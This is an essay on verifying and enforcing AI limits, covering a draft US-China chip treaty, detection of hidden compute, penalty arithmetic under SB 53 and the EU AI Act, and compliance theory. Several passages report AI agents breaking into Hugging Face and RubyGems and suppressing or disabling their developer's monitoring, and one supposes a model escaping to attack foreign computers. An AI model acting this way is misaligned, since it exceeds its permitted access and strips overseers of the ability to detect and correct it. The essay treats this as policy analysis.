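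Inspectors would also follow each new chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a declared facility. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could buy chips fairly freely, but any sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country might join, build up its factories and then leave. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor machines. These export controls would be much like the American ones, except that China would help run them.

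### Inspections and who can block them

Inspectors would monitor declared facilities using cameras, power and network readings, and reruns of work the operator had declared. At first, their main job would be to distinguish training a model from running a finished one. Slow cables between the chips could help, since they hinder training more than they hinder running a finished model for customers. If inspectors could not determine what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

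For undeclared sites, Scher and colleagues propose a faster version of the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, rather than about five days, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

The proposed treaty also reverses the voting rule, which is a serious mistake. The council would have to agree unanimously to start an inspection, instead of needing a large majority to stop one. Because its only members at first would be the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Negotiators could fix this by taking away the accused country's vote.

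The draft provides other ways to learn about a hidden project. The United States and China would each continue their own intelligence work and receive everything the technical body collected. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowers could matter a great deal, as they did in exposing the Soviet biological weapons programme.

### States that refuse, cheat or leave

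A country that broke the treaty, or stayed outside it and began a forbidden project, would normally face trade sanctions and visa bans first. If those failed, or if there was no time for them, any member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The attacker would have to announce what it was targeting and when it would stop. The other members would promise in advance not to treat the attack as aggression.

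A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment before it left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such barriers can fail. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

These threats might stop a small country, but they are much less believable against the United States or China. Bombing a data centre in either country could start a war between nuclear powers, and a government that had already broken the treaty would be unlikely to feel bound by its promise not to retaliate. If one of the two broke the treaty, the more likely sanction is that the other would resume training.

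That sanction works only if the victim notices in time. A country that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Nobody knows how much longer it would need to build a superintelligence. If the treaty destroyed all AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose the chips' other uses.

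### What the draft assumes and what it would cost

The proposal depends on the judgement that a superintelligence built with current methods would be unacceptably likely to kill everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would justify a halt. People who put the risk far lower have little reason to accept the treaty's terms. The plan also assumes that AI progress will keep requiring large numbers of specialised chips, and that the United States and China could together persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join.

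Another assumption is out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models were capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. By October 2026, METR's study of Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up AI research considerably. A treaty signed now would therefore have to control how developers use finished models as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues warned that this would require more invasive monitoring, and that verification would become closer to impossible the longer governments waited.

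The proposal acknowledges that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. It does not estimate the total cost, but inspectors' wages would be a small part of it.

### The task most likely to fail

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, compared this draft with seven other proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026). They divided enforcement of any chip treaty into three tasks: stopping misuse inside monitored sites, keeping new chips from escaping, and finding chips that are already hidden. For each task, they asked what happens as violations require less compute.

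Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be able to handle monitored sites of any size, because whoever controls a building can cut its power. New chips also look manageable, since so few factories make them that governments could halt production if tracking failed. These judgements cover only technical feasibility, not whether governments would agree to the treaty or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

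Hidden chips are a harder problem than chips at monitored sites, because the smaller a site is, the more it looks like the buildings around it. Yet most of the eight proposals concentrate on monitored sites. Two of them, one from Al Ramiah and colleagues and one from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, include no measures for finding hidden sites.

| Chips (H100s) | Power | What shows from outside | Data centres worldwide with at least this power |
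|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Between about 1,300 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

At the smallest size, inspectors who searched electricity records would also have to sort through millions of ordinary businesses with similar power use.

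Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW. They base this on a single small study, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better.

Paper records help too. Epoch AI has located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

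All this describes owners who are not trying to hide. If a government did try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that it could have secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal.

### A run too small to see

Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Over 30 days, or about 2.59 million seconds, that comes to 1.037 × 10^21 operations. A run at the draft's limit would then need

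10^24 ÷ (1.037 × 10^21) ≈ 965 chips.

About 1,000 chips, at about 1 kilowatt each, would draw roughly 1 MW, a tenth of the smallest load that satellites can reliably spot. Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is more than 480 times that number.

A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same 30 days would need about 96,500 chips and nearly 100 MW. Satellites would detect a site of that size unless its owner had gone to great lengths to disguise it. But 10,000 chips, right at the detection limit, could complete the same run in about 290 days, so inspectors could not rely on size alone to catch a violator willing to train more slowly.

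Failing to detect a training run of 10^24 FLOP would not be a disaster today, because the run would probably produce a model no more capable than those already in use. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave this margin. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, in a little over four years 10^24 FLOP would achieve what now takes 10^26. Inspectors would then have to detect dangerous runs at sites that satellites cannot see. The draft's ban on research is supposed to prevent this, which makes it one of the most important provisions, but it is also one of the hardest to verify.

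A higher limit would be much easier to police. Two of the eight proposals, including Aguirre's, would ban only training runs above 10^27 FLOP. A developer would need nearly a million chips and about a gigawatt of power to finish a run that size in 30 days. But developers could still train models with a thousand times more compute than Scher and colleagues would allow.

Governments could also make inspectors' work easier by tracking every new chip before any treaty exists. Inspectors would then only have to search for chips sold before the tracking began, and those wear out or become obsolete. The licences and location checks that the United States is now introducing for other reasons would supply part of the records needed.

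### Checking a facility in layers

A treaty needs several kinds of evidence because each can fail. Harack and colleagues, in their Oxford report, recommend combining four:

- Each country's own satellites and intelligence services, which can reveal undeclared sites.
- Features of the AI chip itself.
- Devices elsewhere in the data centre, for example in its network equipment.
- Inspectors and interviews with staff.

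If three independent checks each have a 40% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.6^3, or about 78%. That chance is lower if the checks share a weakness, such as relying on the same declaration by the operator.

New on-chip mechanisms would take years to reach enough machines, so the useful question is what inspectors could do with the chips that exist. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the result. Harack and colleagues would use it roughly like this:

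1. As the developer's chips work, they produce cryptographic commitments. These work like the hashes in Shavit's scheme and reveal neither the code nor the data.
2. The developer later sends the real code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments.
4. They run the other country's tests on it, for example to check whether the training broke a limit. The tests can stay secret from the developer.
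5. Only the results leave the building.

For chips without this feature, devices that record all network traffic could make the commitments instead. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work. Older chip factories could make them, which would let both countries supervise production and check that the devices contained nothing else.

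Nobody has yet built the neutral data centre. The Oxford team also lists how well confidential computing resists very sophisticated attackers as a subject for research, and under this treaty the attackers would be states. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand them, so their draft begins with on-site inspectors. That seems the right order, because inspectors can start work sooner and the devices can take over tasks as they prove reliable.

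### The politics of 2026

No government has proposed a treaty like this. Scher and colleagues expected as much, and outlined smaller steps that could lead to one. The United States and China might begin with joint declarations, then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of large training runs, and later try out inspections. The initiatives of 2026 correspond to the early steps.

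On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not bind their employers, but it matters for a treaty because the people with the skills to build verification tools had asked for them. Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September. He said pacing meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, and stressed that it did not mean halting training.

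During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Economic officials had already discussed early warnings of potential threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

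A hotline would be useful if, for example, an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers. Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack, but Beijing would have to trust that claim because a hotline provides no independent evidence.

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

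Burnham had some support from Britain's own testing body, the AI Security Institute. It said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The G20 is a sensible place to negotiate the compact because it includes both the United States and China. But its declarations are not legally binding, and the Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI, so the compact would probably be a voluntary commitment between governments unless some of them wrote its terms into law. Britain is in no hurry to do so, since it is putting the international agreement ahead of its own AI bill, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) explains.

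### Objections to a chip treaty

Most countries would have little say in the treaty Scher and colleagues propose. The United States and China could amend it without anyone else's vote, and members would have to open their data centres to foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues reply that the council could admit more countries, and that members would keep their access to chips while outsiders lost theirs. They also cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is also unequal and has 191 parties. States do sometimes accept unequal terms, then, but India or France might still refuse them for a technology on which they expect much of their economic growth to depend.

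Governments will also worry that inspectors are spies. Under the draft, inspectors could not remove data or storage devices, and sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. A working neutral data centre would be a better answer, because nobody from the other country would need to see the data. The lighter rules for sensitive sites are a weakness, since a government planning to cheat would probably do so at a military site.

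The treaty would also give officials new powers over their own citizens, including the power to question researchers and monitor their jobs. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because they think that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. That comparison will persuade only those who expect superintelligence soon. Everyone else would be accepting certain surveillance for a speculative benefit, so the treaty would have to include from the start the safeguards that Scher and colleagues suggest, such as narrow legal powers and shared control.

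The loss of benefits may be the hardest objection to answer. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. During a halt lasting decades, many people could die of diseases that AI would have helped cure. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using today's models and would encourage specialised AI for medicine, drug discovery and self-driving cars. Nobody knows how much of the benefit specialised systems could deliver without further progress in general ones.

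The case for a long halt therefore depends largely on how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. If that is right, most of a long halt would be wasted. Scher and colleagues think five years might not be enough. A short slowdown would still face much of the same verification problem, because the United States and China would each need some way to check the other's chips to be sure it had slowed down.

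## Strength, cost and points of failure compared

The table compares the nine cases, with the two weapons bans in separate rows. Its cost column mixes agencies' budgets, companies' spending and estimates for systems that nobody has built, so only large differences between the figures are meaningful.

| Case | Who would detect a breach | Sanction | Cost to build and run | Time needed | What has weakened it, or would |
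|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges | Researchers, journalists, employees | Embarrassment | Almost nothing | Only signatures | Vague wording, no monitor |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic; now also METR's evaluators | Embarrassment | Testing staff; at least $1 billion over five years planned for evaluation | Months | Anthropic withdrew it |
| California's SB 53 | Watchdogs, whistleblowers, the developer's own reports | Up to $1 million per violation | A few state staff | About a year from bill to law in force | No inspectors; developers can rewrite their frameworks |
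| EU AI Act | AI Office, its expert panel, whistleblowers | Up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal of the model | About 40 safety staff | A year between the first duties and the first powers | Too few experts; doubt about unreleased models |
| US chip export controls | BIS, tips, trade data, journalists | Fines of twice the goods' value; prison | About $55 million a year for enforcement | Short, since BIS needs no vote in Congress | Smuggling; Washington's reversals |
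| Location checks | Servers that time a chip's replies, then inspectors | Those of export law | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Up to a year after a law passes | Stolen keys; chips that never report |
| On-chip limits | The chip | The chip stops, or its owner gets no certificate | $10 million to $100 million to develop; 1% to 2% of a data centre's cost | 5.5 to 8 years | Older chips, better algorithms, shared flaws |
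| Biological weapons ban | Spies and defectors | A complaint to the Security Council | $2.1 million a year | Three years from signing to force | No inspectors |
| Chemical weapons ban | OPCW inspectors | Loss of voting rights | €83 million a year | Four years from signing to force | False declarations; unused powers |
| Draft treaty on AI chips | Inspectors, spies, whistleblowers | Trade sanctions, then sabotage or bombing | No estimate | 120 days to two years to gather the chips, once governments sign | Hidden chips; vetoes over inspections |

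A case that is stronger in one column can be weaker in another. The chemical weapons ban has much better detection than American export controls. But the OPCW's members punished Syria mainly by suspending its vote, while a chip smuggler within reach of American courts can go to prison. A reformer who wants a stronger rule therefore has to decide which weakness to fix.

### Money, time and consent

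Every rung takes money to run, time to build, and the consent of whoever has to sign, enact or obey it. More engineers could probably make on-chip limits available a year or two sooner, but no amount of funding would have prevented Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

Voluntary commitments require little of any of these when they are signed. Consent becomes harder to get later, once keeping the promise means falling behind a rival.

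California's legislators struggled most with winning support for SB 53. According to a California Legislature analysis, passing the bill took amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and kept risk assessments of internally used models from the public. Now that the law exists, a lack of expert staff is a bigger problem for the state than a lack of votes. The EU's AI Office has the same staff shortage on a larger scale, because it has too few people able to use its powers.

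Export controls have lacked resolve from the US government more than they have lacked money. A larger enforcement budget for BIS would not have stopped the government from approving H200 sales. BIS could still use more money, and doubling its $55 million enforcement budget would cost 1% of the charge Nvidia expected from the H20 restriction alone.

Location checks have advanced faster than any other hardware proposal, probably because they need nothing that is very scarce. They are cheap, the software exists, and in December 2026 Congress was close to requiring them.

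On-chip limits first need more time for development, and then the consent of states. Ansari rates remote disablement as needing technical research. Ansari also rates it as politically speculative, because many states would refuse to let anyone else hold that power.

Government consent is by far the scarcest thing a treaty needs. Governments have let even cheap weapons inspectorates run on frozen budgets, which suggests that price was never the main obstacle. Better engineering could still make some governments more willing to join. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring would do this if it reliably separated permitted work from forbidden work, because the permitted work could then continue. They also expect enforcement to cost more as training dangerous models takes less compute, because more people will be able to break the rules.

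### Real penalties in the deterrence condition

Suppose a company would gain $100 million by breaking a rule. Under the deterrence condition, the chance of getting caught times the penalty must exceed $100 million.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have allowed much larger penalties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, they could reach 10% of the cost of compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The table compares these caps with two others, assuming a model with $2 billion of compute and a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

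| Rule | Largest penalty | Chance of getting caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | None is high enough |
| SB 53 before amendment, one violation | $10 million | None is high enough |
| SB 1047, first violation | $200 million | Over 50% |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill), one violation lasting a year | $365 million | Over 27% |
| SB 1047, later violation | $600 million | Over 17% |
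| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | Over 7% |

SB 53 could deter this breach only if the state proved more than 100 separate violations. The cut from $10 million to $1 million made no difference here, because both figures are too small to deter it. The cut does matter for breaches worth a few million dollars, such as skipping an expensive round of tests.

The EU figure comes from

$100 million ÷ (3% × $50 billion) ≈ 6.7%.

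The 6.7% is harder to reach than it looks because it has to cover every step from breach to payment. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the chances that someone notices the breach, that the Commission proves it and that the fine survives in court are each 40%, the company pays only 6.4% of the time. The expected fine is then $96 million, so breaking the rule is still profitable.

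The Commission would also have to impose the maximum fine. If it imposed a tenth of that, $150 million, the chance would have to exceed 67%. A few months' lead could be worth more than the maximum fine to a company valued at more than a trillion dollars.

### What the sum leaves out

SB 53 caps its own fines but leaves existing legal remedies in place, so a developer can still face other lawsuits. In California's case against OpenAI, the state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. With two companies named, it would have to prove 20,000 violations to reach $100 million.

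The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, as Xinhua reports. That changes the sum, because a company that gets caught then loses its gain G as well as paying the sanction S. Breaking the rule stops paying when

p × (S + G) > G.

Even if a company must give up its profits from a violation, a $1 million penalty still deters it only if the chance of detection exceeds 99%. With the EU's $1.5 billion penalty, taking back profits lowers the required chance only from 6.7% to 6.3%. Losing the profits leaves a company roughly where it started, so a company with a fair chance of escaping detection comes out ahead on average unless it also faces a heavy fine.

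Reputational damage is hard to measure. OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion two months after its models broke into Hugging Face, so investors do not seem to have punished it much. Customers and recruits may judge it differently. The research delays that OpenAI attributes to its tighter security were also a kind of penalty, though not a legal one.

Losing a market could cost far more than the largest fine. If a company with a $50 billion turnover earned $10 billion a year from its model in Europe, a six-month withdrawal order would cost it $5 billion in sales. But officials would hesitate to issue such an order if European businesses depended on the model.

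Personal liability is the largest omission. SB 53's penalties and the EU's fines fall on companies, so shareholders pay for an executive's decision. People can go to prison for violating export law, and the Justice Department arrested an executive in the Supermicro case. Even a small risk of prison could deter a manager whose bonus depends on an early launch more than a fine that somebody else pays. But that risk might also make managers hide incidents they would otherwise report.

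### Where promises fail under competition

The same faults recur across the cases:

- Vague wording: the 2023 White House signatories promised to "empower" their safety teams, which could mean almost anything.
- No monitor: the White House arranged for nobody to check whether companies kept those pledges.
- Freedom to amend: Anthropic removed its promise to pause from its own policy, without needing anyone else's agreement.
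- A competitor clause: Google DeepMind's safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.
- Late disclosure: the public learned of the alleged attack on RubyGems by OpenAI's agents four months afterwards, from outside researchers.
- Governments that relax their own rules: Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed its sale again in July.

Competition makes these faults matter, although it does not cause most of them. A vague promise can work well enough while a company has time to spare, but when a rival is about to launch, managers have a reason to choose the least demanding interpretation.

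Vague wording persists even at the legally binding levels of the ladder. OpenAI's framework under SB 53 applies risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and the EU's duty to report serious incidents leaves room to argue about what counts as serious. Chips can't enforce vague rules, so engineers have to turn each rule into a number, such as a count of operations. This removes the argument over meaning, but the number may become a poor measure of danger as algorithms improve.

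Stronger rungs usually have a monitor, but the monitor may not get the evidence it needs. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The EU is better placed because it can fine a company up to the same 3% for incomplete or misleading answers as for the original breach, so a developer gains less by withholding documents.

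A developer may also lack the evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it realised it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, adds that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Even an honest company cannot report what its monitors missed, which weakens every scheme that relies on a developer's own logs, including SB 53's incident reports, the EU's requests for documents and, to some extent, embedded evaluators. Meters on the chips would help with unauthorised computing, but they would not show that an agent had broken into somebody else's database.

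Commitments become harder to amend as other parties gain a say in them. SB 53 still lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons, whereas a shared chip licence would require the agreement of several governments. A treaty member can usually leave, but the draft chip treaty would require it to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters first.

A treaty at the top of the ladder has its own version of the competitor clause, since the United States or China would probably resume training if the other broke the treaty. Inspectors would supply evidence of the breach, whereas a company can invoke its own clause on a guess.

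Any rung that relies on finding breaches after they happen can find them late. Western governments took about 16 years to learn the scale of the Soviet biological programme. A missed location check might reveal a stolen chip after weeks, while an expiring licence would stop the chip working within days. In a close race, only the expiring licence would reliably take effect in time.

The sixth fault gets worse higher up the ladder, because moving up shifts discretion from companies to governments, which have rivals of their own. A company cannot relax an export control, but the government that wrote it can, and has already done so. Whoever approves chip licences could grant them freely to a favoured firm. Congress could override SB 53 without California's consent.

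### Does compliance need punishment?

Treaty scholars have argued for decades over whether sanctions matter as much as the deterrence condition implies. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that they mostly do not.

Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how often states obey their treaties. They ask how anyone would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore assume that states generally tend to comply, because this assumption is useful for improving treaties, and they give several reasons to support it. Governments choose what to sign, so a treaty already reflects their interests to some degree. Reassessing whether each rule is worth following takes effort that officials would rather spend elsewhere. Bureaucracies also operate by following rules, so an official who proposes openly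 breaking one will find it hard to justify.

Chayes and Chayes argue that most breaches are not calculated. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) summarises the causes they propose as ambiguous wording, states' limited capacity, and social or economic changes beyond states' control. Punishment helps with none of these, and Chayes and Chayes consider it costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They prefer clearer rules, practical help, ways to settle disputes, and openness, which can deter even a deliberate cheat because early discovery removes much of the benefit of cheating.

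Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is often high without much enforcement, but they object to the conclusion that enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who cuts her orchestras' rehearsals, counts their wrong notes, and finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose their treaties, so a good compliance record may only show that they promised to do what they would have done anyway.

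Downs and colleagues call the missing variable the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate it with two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. As the promised cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their model, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5% cut, but even the threat of retaliating forever supports a cut of only about 37%. The figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but the reasoning holds whenever the temptation grows faster than the benefit. Retaliation must take away at least as much as the cheating state gained, which is the deterrence condition if cheating is assumed to be detected.

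An example from Chayes and Chayes supports the other side by showing that perfect compliance with a shallow rule can leave the problem unsolved. Members of the whaling convention fully respected their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Several AI cases fit Chayes and Chayes well. Anthropic finished a round of safety tests three days late because thorough testing was hard, and the company had little to gain from the delay. No company can yet protect its models against the most capable state hackers, however large the fine for failing. Incident-reporting rules are unclear enough that honest lawyers could disagree about what to report. Clearer definitions and more trained auditors would help in all these cases.

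Their account of bureaucracies also predicts how a company's commitments erode. Opponents of a rule inside an organisation usually argue over its meaning rather than propose breaking it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month the standard took effect, and OpenAI appears to read the EU's reporting duty narrowly. Neither announced that it would ignore a rule. This is a reason to expect more disputes over definitions than open defiance, and to write the definitions carefully.

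But the rules that burden developers most fit the argument of Downs and colleagues better. The accord of 2026 mostly restates what its signatories already did, so a perfect compliance record would prove little. SB 53 is also shallow. According to the findings in the State of California text, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. Anthropic's promise to pause was much deeper, and the company withdrew it when keeping it began to look expensive. Ambiguity did not cause that decision, since everyone understood what a pause meant. It also did not cause the Soviet weapons programme or the alleged diversion of Supermicro servers.

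Downs and colleagues' argument also has a limit. Their tariff example is a prisoner's dilemma, but developers who truly fear what a race would produce may be in a trust dilemma instead. In that case, Chayes and Chayes would be right that openness can be enough, even for a deep agreement.

If a developer would do most of what a rule requires anyway, as with publishing a framework, clear wording and competent staff will probably achieve more than a larger fine. A rule that would make a developer give up a lead, such as a training limit, needs either a sanction that exceeds the value of the lead or convincing evidence that every rival is giving up the same.

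### Whether the rungs must come in order

The United States imposed export controls on AI chips in October 2022, nine months before the first White House pledges and more than three years before SB 53 took effect. A strong rung of the ladder can therefore come before weaker ones, at least when it binds foreigners. It is less clear whether early pledges make a later domestic law easier to pass.

SB 53 is the best evidence that voluntary commitments lead to binding rules. Legislators had working safety frameworks to copy, and according to their findings, they made reporting mandatory because not all developers were reporting consistently. New York and Illinois then passed their own laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

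Ziosi and colleagues defend such laws as a way out of a dilemma: acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may allow serious harm. This is a good argument for a weak law that makes companies disclose evidence, but it gives less support to a pledge without reporting, which would teach legislators very little.

Critics answer that a promise can take the place of a law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. The 2023 pledges were supposed to last until regulation arrived, and Congress has still not passed any. But the record does not show that the pledges caused the delay. Congress might have been just as slow without them, since its members also disagree about overriding state laws, and California and the EU passed laws while the same companies were making the same promises.

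A weak law can also displace a stronger one, and California offers evidence for the critics who say so. Pho recounts that eight of the state's members of Congress intervened over SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it. The narrower law that followed did not cover the first serious incident. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Nobody can know whether auditors would have found the flaws in OpenAI's test environment, but the bill would have required someone outside the company to examine its safeguards.

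OpenAI's reversal on SB 53, which Constantin reported, is harder to classify. The timing suggests that the hack prompted it, though a supporter of gradual steps could say that a year under a mild law made a stricter one acceptable. If the hack was the cause, the political will for a higher rung came from a public failure rather than from time spent on a lower one.

Another risk of starting with a weak agreement is that verification may be harder to add later. Governments have never managed to add inspectors to the biological weapons ban, while the chemical weapons ban had them from the start. Two treaties are too few to establish a rule, and the weapons differed in other ways. Still, parties to a weak agreement already have the restraint they wanted from each other, so they may see less reason to accept intrusive checks.

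The EU reversed the usual order by passing the law before developers and officials wrote the voluntary code, so companies could help work out the details without delaying the duty itself. Legislators elsewhere could do the same where they agree that a duty is necessary but do not yet know which tests or safeguards to require.

Hardware controls take years to put in place. If governments first spent three years finding out whether pledges and reporting laws were enough, Ansari's estimates imply that secure on-chip limits would not be widespread until between mid-2035 and the end of 2037. By then, chipmaking may no longer be concentrated enough for governments to impose them. Governments can fund the engineering now without deciding whether to use the limits.

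Some steps have to come before others for practical reasons. A regulator cannot license chips individually without knowing their identities, and inspectors need to know roughly how many chips exist to tell how many are missing. Auditors need agreed criteria, which standards bodies have not finished writing. This work could begin under any of the present laws, and most of it would be useful even if no treaty followed.
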